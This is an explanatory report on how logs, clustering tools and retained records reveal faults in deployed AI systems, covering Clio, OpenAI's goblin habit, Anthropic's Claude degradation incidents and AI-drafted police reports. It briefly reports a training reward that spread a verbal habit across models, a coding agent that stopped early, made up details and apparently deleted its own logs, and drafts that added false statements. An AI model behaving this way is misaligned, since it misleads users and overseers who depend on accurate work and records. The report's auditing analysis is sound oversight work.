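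Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains several ways this happens. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none, so the retailer should ask what, "if anything", the customer is dissatisfied with. The instructions for naming clusters encourage clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a cluster named "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also give different clusters. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics, since the original tests did not cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

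Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to understand what each category contains. Sharma and colleagues sorted conversations first and then clustered them, and the clusters revealed a mistake in the ratings. They were looking for users who submit to the AI as an authority, but one cluster of flagged conversations contained users who made the AI call them "Master".

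### What the retailer would not see

The minimum cluster size delays detection. In the invented example, complaints reach the minimum of 20 only in the seventh week. If one affected customer in 50 complains, about 1,000 people have had a wrong answer by then. In general, if the minimum is m conversations and a share c of affected people complain, about m/c people are affected before the minimum is reached. The weekly check of 20 answers from the suspect page would have detected the error after about 155 people, but somebody had to suspect the page first. An error that affects only 500 people might produce ten complaints and never reach the minimum. Anthropic now merges some undersized clusters with others, which keeps those conversations in the count but makes the pattern harder to recognise.

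When affected customers do not complain, their conversations look like any others about returns, and the model that summarises them does not have the current policy. The retailer could add the retrieved page's version as a facet, since code can copy it from the log. Staff could then see which clusters relied on the March version, but would still need other evidence that that version was wrong.

A cluster's description leaves out the order number, the exact wording and the retrieved page, all of which staff would need to reproduce a suspected error. To write to the affected customers, they would also need to trace the cluster back to the accounts, which Anthropic allows when it runs Clio for safety but not for research. Clio is therefore more useful for deciding which full-context logs to open than for replacing them.

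### Privacy objections and Anthropic's replies

Some users may find it invasive for a company to analyse their conversations, even if no person reads them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that publishing the method is better than using it secretly. They consulted civil liberties groups, restricted access, and left out analysis by location. These measures limit what Anthropic can do with the results, but users still have to trust the company to follow them.

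A more technical objection is that Clio's protections depend on models to detect private details. Formal methods such as differential privacy instead put a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues tested their own copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. They found that an outsider who already knew a few facts about a person could learn that person's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases, and they conclude that layers of informal protection are not enough.

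Anthropic replies that such an attack would be extremely difficult in practice. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study takes place or what its research question is, and those conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large number of others. In 2026, the company gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

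Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider outside researchers, or people who know them, as possible attackers. The two results are compatible because the audit tested one set of published data against an outsider, while the experiment tested the design against a stronger attacker. Neither result shows that anyone has exposed a real user.

After the audit, Anthropic decided to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. A higher minimum protects privacy but delays the detection of errors. If the retailer raised its minimum from 20 to 40, the complaints would not appear until the fourteenth week, after about 2,000 wrong answers.

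### Counting goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used a much simpler method to find out why its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. The word's use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

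With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and staff compared responses by the personality that the user had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as under all other settings together.

Clio would probably have missed this, because a two-sentence summary of a programming question would be unlikely to mention a stray goblin. The count worked because the word was easy to search for and OpenAI could match each response to its personality setting. But someone first had to suspect the word, and counting alone could not always show whether a word was being misused. When staff later looked for other creatures, most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

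The pattern was concentrated in one setting, which suggested where to look for the cause. The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. Staff then examined the model's training, in which a scoring system rewards some answers and so makes similar ones more likely. For the same task, they compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that did not. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

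This did not yet explain the one-third of mentions that came from other settings. During training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, so the habit had apparently spread. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Training a model on its own earlier answers can reinforce such a habit.

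OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the score that favoured creatures and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

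## Two periods of degraded Claude responses

Users complained in August 2025 and again in March 2026 that Claude had become worse. Both times, the complaints were vague and contradicted each other, and several faults with different causes overlapped. Anthropic had no single word to search for, whereas OpenAI could trace its problem by counting the word "goblin". Anthropic later published an account of each period, and customers who had kept their own logs also analyzed the second.

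### Three faults at once in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first period to the systems that run the models. On 5 August, these systems began misrouting some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. These requests got worse answers. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

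The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third came from new code for choosing each token, which Anthropic released on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). This code triggered a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely token from the choice. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

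| Fault | Where it occurred | Start | Repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4, mostly on Anthropic's own services | 5 August | Fix released 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September | 30–44 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, only on Anthropic's own services | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–18 |

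Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not connect the increase with that day's traffic change because such changes are routine.

The complaints also seemed inconsistent because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so one person could get a series of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

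### Fields that would have separated the faults

In the last week of August, Sonnet 4 had the first two faults and perhaps the third. A single error rate for Sonnet 4 would have combined them. To separate them, staff would have needed different log fields for each fault.

Logging the length of each request and the type of server that handled it would have been enough to detect the routing fault. A program can count short requests that arrive at servers meant for long ones, without anybody judging the answers. That count would have shown the problem on 5 August if somebody had thought to set it up.

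Detecting the corrupted output would require logging the platform, chip type and server settings version, and checking for characters that do not belong in the answer. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. On live traffic, such a check would raise false alarms on requests for Thai translations, but a sudden rise in flagged responses on TPU servers alone would still stand out.

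The token-selection fault would have been the hardest to isolate. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it came and went depending on which calculations ran just before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A useful record would have included the version of the selection code, the compiler version and the batch size. Comparing models would have helped more than the release date alone, because the output-corruption fault began at about the same time on the same kind of chip, while Haiku 3.5 had only the token-selection fault. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code from it as a precaution.

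To illustrate how much difference the server type makes, suppose that 10% of answers are normally bad, but 30% are bad when they come from the wrong servers.

| Share of requests on wrong servers | Overall rate of bad answers | Random answers to grade | Answers to grade from the wrong servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.16% | About 220,000 | About 25 |
| 16% | 13.2% | About 600 | About 25 |

The last two columns give the number of answers staff would have to grade for an 80% chance of noticing the problem, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Without knowing the server type, they had almost no chance of finding the fault before 29 August by grading answers.

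Anthropic probably did have this information. It later calculated the share of misrouted requests for each platform and even for a single hour, so its systems must have kept some record of where requests went. In its postmortem, Anthropic blamed the lack of a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Staff can sort complaints by server type and by the versions in use if each complaint includes the request's identifier and the request's record includes those details. The record would also need the version of the traffic rules, since the change on 29 August altered neither a model nor a prompt.

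### Why tests and engineers missed them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and gives it to a small group of users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. An agent that writes a faulty line of code may see the error message, correct the line and pass the test. The user waits longer and may pay for extra tokens, but the score is the same. The transcript would include the error and its correction, so counting corrected errors in each run could have been more sensitive than counting passes.

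Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run even without a fault. It promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Testing on those systems matters especially for the routing fault, because tests on separate servers cannot find a mistake in how live requests are assigned to servers.

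Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when and how its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not look at many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The postmortem does not estimate how many days this added.

Privacy probably doesn't explain the slow start. Engineers could have counted requests by length and server type without reading anyone's messages. Privacy restrictions matter more once staff know something is wrong and want to see an example, such as the exact prompt that produced a Thai word.

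Relaxing the restrictions would have meant letting employees read private conversations to look for a fault that, for most of August, affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests. Tools like Clio avoid this, but they are better suited to broad measurements than to reproducing a bug. For example, Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25%. For debugging, the company promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep sending feedback.

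### A complaint with 6,852 sessions behind it

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands, and saves each session on the programmer's own computer, including the prompts, responses and tool calls. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint on 2 April 2026. She said Claude Code had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* says she had linked to the account in a LinkedIn post three weeks earlier. TechRadar quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

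*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), posted online, gives the full analysis behind the complaint. It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it using the logs of an engineer named Ben, so the data seem to come largely from one person's work. Most of the January logs are missing because, according to the engineer, Claude had deleted them.

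| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first figure is the number of times the agent opened a file divided by the number of times it edited one. A program computes this without an LLM judge. It is a plausible measure because an agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code. In some cases, the agent inserted new code between a comment and the function that the comment described. Self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" in the agent's output, and interruptions are times when the user stopped the agent while it was working.

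The engineer had written a script that checks the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue?" and "known limitation", and makes the agent keep working if it finds one. The analysis also reports that the script made the agent continue 173 times between 8 and 25 March, and never before that. News coverage repeated the figure of 173 widely.

The zero is not very informative, however. The engineer added each phrase after the agent had used it in an incident, so the script may not have existed in February. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison. The count also depends on how many sessions were running. The categories in the report add up to 149, but the daily counts add up to 176.

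Some of the phrases could also be true. The script flags every time the agent describes a failure as an "existing bug", but one user in the online discussion pointed out that some of the bugs Claude had described this way had already existed.

### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Until early March, the local logs included text from the model's reasoning. This text was missing from 1.5% of the reasoning blocks on 5 March, 58.4% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March.

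Each block still had a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, and that only Anthropic has the key. Encryption hides the content of the reasoning, but longer reasoning still produces a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks that had both readable reasoning and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The analysis could therefore estimate the length of hidden reasoning by multiplying the signature's length by a constant, about 0.38 based on its figures. For example, a signature of 1,464 characters corresponds to about 553 characters of reasoning.

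| Period | Estimated median length of a reasoning block |
|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1–5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

This is a clever use of a field that Anthropic included for another purpose, but it assumes that Anthropic did not change how it makes signatures when it began to hide the text, which nobody outside the company can check. McCanna also notes that the visible text is only a summary of the reasoning, so the true lengths would be greater. Neither problem undermines the evidence for the February drop, because the logs still contained the text then and the engineer could count its characters directly.

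The estimates contradict the report's main claim that the loss of quality coincided precisely with the hiding of the reasoning. By these figures, the reasoning had become about two-thirds shorter before Anthropic hid any of it, and its length hardly changed afterwards.

The report also compares hours of the day to test whether Anthropic cut back on reasoning when its servers were busy. After 8 March, the median ranged from 373 characters at 7 p.m. Pacific time to 3,281 at 1 a.m. The report concludes that the amount of reasoning probably depended on demand. But the 1 a.m. figure comes from only 13 blocks, and the engineer may have given the agent different work at night. The local logs also do not record how busy the servers were. Anthropic has said it never intentionally degrades its models, and these figures are too weak to contradict that.

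### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw. He said the model still reasoned as before, and that leaving out the summaries made responses faster. He suggested that Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs.

He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Opus 4.6 had come out on 9 February with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason about each request. On 3 March, the team had lowered the default effort from high to medium because it judged medium the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. The program had displayed a message explaining the change and how to reverse it.

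Cherny's point about missing text is reasonable, but the number of file reads per edit does not depend on the reasoning text. The point also does not explain the shorter reasoning in February. Adaptive thinking fits that drop better, since the period of long reasoning in the analysis ends on 8 February, one day before the change.

According to the blog post *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo replied that her team had already been using maximum effort without any benefit. In the discussion below Cherny's reply, the author of the analysis added that adaptive thinking had been off as well. Neither says exactly when they had changed these settings. Adaptive thinking could explain the drop only if it was still on in mid-February, and a log of each session's settings would show whether it was.

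Cherny then asked users for examples, and one sent five transcripts. Cherny read them and checked them against Anthropic's telemetry, the measurements the program sends to the company. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the errors. The agent had produced no reasoning in the turns where it made something up, such as a version number or a list of software packages. The turns with long reasoning were correct.

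This comparison is more convincing than the one between February and March because the user and the work were the same. But it is very small, and the user had picked sessions that had gone wrong. To judge how much the missing reasoning mattered, we would also need to know how many turns without reasoning were fine. Cherny advised users to switch off adaptive thinking temporarily. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had submitted the transcripts soon posted more examples of poor results.

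### How the dates fit together

Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The models and the API through which other companies use them were working normally.

| Change | In force | Days | Overlap with the logs behind Laurenzo's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | 34 | From 4 March, in sessions that used the default |
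| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a pause of over an hour | 26 March–10 April | 15 | The last week |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16–20 April | 4 | None |

Cherny had dated the first change to 3 March. Most of the decline in the logs came before any of these dates. In the week of 23 February, the agent was already down to 3.2 file reads per edit. In the following weeks, the figure was 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6. Anthropic's three changes could therefore explain a drop from about 3 to about 2, but not the earlier drop from 6.6.

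The lower effort setting is a plausible cause of part of the later decline. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that effort affects how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking with the user, as well as how long it reasons. One would expect a lower setting to lead to fewer file reads and more questions like "should I continue?" But if the engineer was already using maximum effort in early March, the new default did not apply to him.

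Adaptive thinking matches the February decline better, although Anthropic did not list it among the three causes. File reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week it was introduced to 2.8 the week after. However, the largest drop, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the following week, came before adaptive thinking was introduced. The 21.8 figure covers only three days of logs, and the engineer may have spent those days getting to know some code and the next week changing it. If an ordinary change in the work can move the measure that much, it could also partly explain the smaller drops that followed.

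Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints reflected real problems in the software around the models. That is a fair conclusion about the complaints as a whole, but it does not confirm Laurenzo's explanation, because most of the faults Anthropic found occurred too late to have caused what her report describes.

### Finding the three changes

Anthropic began investigating in early March and again had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall picture was as confusing as in 2025. The company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The continuous tests of the model servers that it had promised in September would not have been enough, because the faults were in the program that sends requests to those servers.

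Anthropic had lowered the effort setting deliberately, so nobody had to track down a bug. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waiting times, but it had underestimated how much users would mind the difference. Some users did not know about the change, and one wrote that he had lost about a day of work before noticing the new default. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Anthropic had made the change quietly, although a spokesperson said the list of updates had mentioned it. After Anthropic's admission, Fortune (2026) reported that some users had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

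The deleted reasoning was caused by a bug, which was harder to find. When somebody returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove older reasoning once, to make the next request cheaper. Instead, it removed older reasoning again with every new message, so the agent kept losing its record of why it had made its earlier changes. Reviews by people and programs, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

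The bug also left a trace that staff could have detected without reading conversations. Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache to avoid processing it again. After the bug altered the earlier part of a conversation, the stored version no longer matched, and the servers had to reprocess the text. Anthropic believes this is why other users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. If its logs recorded cache failures, the program version and the time since the previous message, staff could have compared sessions with and without a long pause. The difference in cache failures should have been obvious, and it would have connected two complaints that seemed unrelated.

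The instruction to write less limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt.

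Customers could have made the same comparison only if they knew when the prompt had changed. In the discussion reported by InfoQ (2026), one user objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt without notice after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. Recording the prompt's version in the local log would at least let customers compare their results before and after a change.

InfoQ also describes a possible cause that Anthropic's account leaves out. Claude Code sometimes passes part of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model, and Reddit users suspected it was doing so more often. In the logs behind Laurenzo's complaint, 26% of the March requests came from agents that another agent had started. If more work went to a weaker model, results would get worse on average even if the main model had not changed. To test this, staff need a log of the model's name for every call, not just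 one name for the whole session.

### What the customer's logs established

The logs are strong evidence that the agent's behavior changed in this engineer's sessions. In the first period, 72 of its roughly 1,160 edits were to files it had not recently read. Between 8 and 23 March, 5,028 of about 14,900 were. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The logs also show that the visible reasoning became much shorter in February and disappeared in March.

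They are much weaker evidence about the cause. Claw Times reports that Laurenzo described a "very consistent, high complexity work environment", but an appendix to the analysis describes a large change in the work. In February, the engineer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, the number rose to between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects. The expansion came too late to explain the drop in file reads in mid-February, but it could have contributed to the March figures. Somebody who supervises ten agents may interrupt them more often than somebody who supervises two, even if each agent works as well as before.

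The first period also provides a thin baseline. Its share of edits implies roughly 16,000 tool calls, about 7% of the total. This casts doubt on another claim in the report, that requests rose 80-fold between February and March and that much of the increase was waste. The report counts 1,498 requests for all of February, so 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks or so would mean more than ten per request, compared with about two in March. The February count is therefore probably incomplete and can't be used to work out how much the lower quality cost.

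None of the measures directly tests whether the agent's code was correct. The agent could have read fewer files because it no longer needed to, although the growing number of interruptions makes that less likely. But the engineer was convinced that the agent had become worse, so he may have become quicker to interrupt it. Broken builds, or changes that the engineer later had to undo, would have been better evidence.

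The team could have tested some of the suspected causes with a controlled comparison. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so the team could have restored a project to its state in early February and given the same 20 tasks to an old and a new version of Claude Code. Each version would attempt every task several times with the same model and effort setting, and a grader would score the results without knowing which version produced them. The team could also have compared results with adaptive thinking on and off. Changes on Anthropic's servers would be harder to test this way, because customers cannot undo them.

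### The value of logs that customers keep

*The Claude Code Nerf* describes the local session files as an audit log that the customer keeps, and argues that this log matters more for holding a company to account than the company's list of updates or benchmark scores. Around the time Laurenzo complained, an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed normal results. With the session files, she could bring Anthropic something more specific than a feeling that the agent had got worse, even if her explanation was partly wrong.

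Customers can also read their own sessions in full, whereas Anthropic's engineers had to ask for examples. A user's transcripts and the company's telemetry are most useful together. Cherny had both for the five submitted sessions, so he could rule out the effort setting in them. The analysis proposes monitoring phrases such as "no, keep going" across all users as an early warning. A program could count these without showing anybody the conversations, though it would need a baseline from a time when the agent was working well.

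Local logs would have been less useful in 2025. A customer could have found a Thai word in an English answer, but not the type of server that produced it. Customers also see only their own work, so they cannot tell whether other people have the same problem.

Even these logs were nearly lost because, according to the analysis, Claude Code deletes session files after 20 days by default. On 2 April, a user with that setting would have had records going back only to about 13 March, when the reasoning text was already gone and the agent was making only about two file reads per edit. The user would have had no records of better behavior for comparison. The author now recommends keeping the files for 365 days.

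## Police reports and medical notes whose drafts or recordings are deleted

Some AI tools draft police reports from body camera recordings, or medical notes from recorded consultations, and the officer or clinician then corrects and signs the draft. The organisation could keep the recording, the draft and the final text. Which errors it can find later depends on which of these it keeps.

### From body camera to signed report

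Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, writes reports from the audio of body-camera recordings and does not use the video. The table follows the process in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026).

| Stage | What happens | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The camera uploads the audio after the officer stops recording | The recording, for the department's retention period |
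| Transcript | Software turns the speech into text | The transcript, with the recording |
| Officer's input | The officer enters the type of incident and can type or dictate further facts | The type of incident and whether the officer added facts, but not the added words |
| Draft | A language model writes about 200 to 800 words and marks gaps for missing information | The original draft, if the department has switched this on |
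| Editing | The officer corrects the draft and fills the gaps | No intermediate versions |
| Signature | The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report | The final report and the wording of the statement |

Departments can switch on safeguards against careless reviewing. One inserts absurd sentences, for example about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer has to delete before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change 10–40% of the words, but moving words around counts as changing them. Both make it harder to submit a draft untouched, but an officer can satisfy both without comparing the draft with the recording.

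By default, a newly created user role can read transcripts and use Draft One but cannot play the recordings. If the transcript contains a misheard sentence, the draft will repeat it, and a person with that role cannot check either against the recording.

### Drafts that vanished with the browser tab

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using public records and the company's manuals. It found that the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into another records system and closed the browser tab, the draft was gone. An Axon product manager had said in a panel discussion that this was "by design" because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

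Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes Axon's reply to the findings, which said that Draft One mirrors ordinary police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report. An Axon employee had also compared it to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a document. EFF objects that an officer using a word processor writes every version, whereas Draft One writes the first one. Axon's comparison is reasonable for the officer's later edits but weak for the first draft, which is the best evidence of what the software got wrong.

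EFF also found that some departments could not tell which reports the software had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a notice in each report and could search for the words "draft one". Of the two, only Palm Beach could have identified the reports to check if Axon had discovered a fault in the software. Axon's current guide describes a usage report covering all of a department's users, which should make these reports easier to find.

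Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One*, dated June 2025, shortly before EFF published its findings, describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with the submitted reports and summarises the officers' edits without personal details. Axon can keep the summaries for up to seven years, and departments can withdraw from the programme. The summaries could reveal a recurring mistake, such as a street name that the software repeatedly transcribes incorrectly, but they would miss any mistake that every officer overlooks because they cover only the officers' changes.

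### Whose mistake it was

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test in which Australian police used Draft One on a past case. According to the draft, someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the footage reported that the woman had said there were no threats.

The officer caught this error because the footage still existed. If the police had kept only a signed report containing the sentence, they would have had the same problem as with the retailer's answer about the sofa. No one could have told from the final text whether the error came from a misheard word, the language model misreading a correct transcript, or the officer's own additions.

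In Heber City, Utah, an AI tool wrote in a draft police report that an officer had turned into a frog. Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* that the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The officer corrected the draft, but this could easily happen again, since officers often enter homes where a television is on. If the film had been a crime drama, the error would have been harder to notice, because a line about a gun could have looked like part of the incident.

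Experienced readers cannot reliably tell from the final text whether AI helped write a police report. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) describes a study in which 92 senior law enforcement officers did no better than chance at recognising AI-assisted reports. They still rated those reports as less accurate, which moved a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. The ratings reflect how accurate the reports seemed, so they are weak evidence of how many errors the reports contained.

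Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) describes a talk in which Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warned that officers may check their first few AI drafts closely and then stop after dozens of good ones. A defence lawyer may later ask such an officer which statements the software added, and if the draft has been deleted, the officer can only guess.

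### Four ways to keep the records

In a hypothetical example, a department writes 1,000 reports with a tool like Draft One. In 40 drafts, the software attributes a statement to someone who never made it. Officers correct 30 of these errors and miss 10. In 10 other reports, an officer adds a false statement of the same kind to a correct draft. The final reports therefore contain 20 false statements.

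| Records kept | 10 software errors that officers missed | 10 errors that officers added | 30 software errors that officers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | Cannot be found | Cannot be found | Cannot be found |
| Draft and final report | The words clearly come from the software, but they may be true | The officer clearly added the words, but they may be true | The change is visible, but not which version is right |
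| Recording and final report | Can be found, source unknown | Can be found, source unknown | Cannot be found |
| All three | Can be found and traced to the software | Can be found and traced to the officer | Can be found |

A reviewer who has only the recordings and final reports can find the 20 false statements by listening to everything, but can't tell that the software and the officers each caused half. The reviewer also needs the drafts to learn that the software made a false statement in 4% of them and that officers caught three-quarters of those statements.

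Keeping both the draft and the final report lets a program compare them without anyone listening to a recording. If a software update doubles the number of false statements from 40 to 80 and officers still catch three-quarters, corrections will rise from 30 to 60. Staff could notice that within weeks. But if the software stays the same and tired officers catch only 10 of the 40 errors, corrections will fall from 30 to 10. The software will seem to have improved, although its errors in final reports have tripled from 10 to 30. Staff can avoid this mistake by listening to a sample of the recordings.

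Even with all three records, a department can't always tell where a statement in a draft came from. Suppose a draft says that a driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions alcohol on the recording. The officer may have typed this detail before the software wrote the draft, or the software may have made it up. Draft One records that the officer added something, but not what they added. The department would also have to keep the officer's input to tell these cases apart.

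### What California's law requires

California passed SB 524 in October 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, applies to official police reports that an agency writes fully or partly with AI.

| Required | Not required |
|---|---|
| The first draft, for as long as the agency keeps the official report | Later drafts, or what the officer typed or dictated beforehand |
| An audit trail, for the same period, that identifies the user and any footage used | The software version |
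| A notice that the report was written fully or partly with AI, and the name of each program | Marking which sentences the software wrote |
| The officer's signature, confirming that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true | A comparison of the report with the recording |

SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify the footage but does not require departments to keep it, although La Nación's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* says it does. Other rules may require a department to keep the recording, but SB 524 by itself guarantees only the draft and the final report, the second row of the earlier table. EFF supported the bill because these show who wrote a sentence, but they are often not enough to check whether the sentence is true.

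Under the law, a draft also does not count as the officer's statement. This presumably protects an officer from having the software's mistakes quoted in court as an earlier version of their story. It also removes one reason to delete the drafts.

EFF had pointed out that Draft One could not comply with the bill because it saved no drafts. According to Axon's guide, the company would add an option in December 2025 to retain them. This option is off by default, so a department that overlooks it will keep losing its first drafts. A second setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recordings behind it. If a department keeps recordings for two years and reports for ten, this setting would delete the drafts eight years before the reports. Axon warns departments not to use it in that situation. The software logs each deletion, so an auditor can at least see that a draft existed.

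It is less clear which text counts as the first draft. SB 524 defines it as the initial narrative that AI alone produces, while Axon saves the version that the officer reviews before inserting it into the report. If an officer rejects one draft, adds some facts and generates another, the law's wording seems to fit the rejected draft and Axon's seems to fit the one the officer used. An investigator would want both drafts, because a false statement that appears in only one may be a chance error.

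### Police departments in 2026

Shortly before the law took effect, San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) told officers that the department did not authorise any generative AI program for writing reports. By July 2026, the department was asking companies about such programs, according to Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). The department hoped to free officers to answer more calls. Los Angeles has signed a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a tool for drafting summaries from body-camera audio. Officers there will have to review their reports before submitting them. El Segundo Police Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026) is stricter and prohibits or tightly limits AI-written content.

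Fresno was already using Draft One when the governor signed SB 524. In KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), a police spokesperson said that the software already produced the required audit trail and that the department was working with its vendor on preservation. This matches Axon's guide, which describes a trail that identifies the user and the recordings. Departments had lacked the first draft, but keeping it will reveal recurring errors only if someone compares drafts with final reports, which SB 524 doesn't require.

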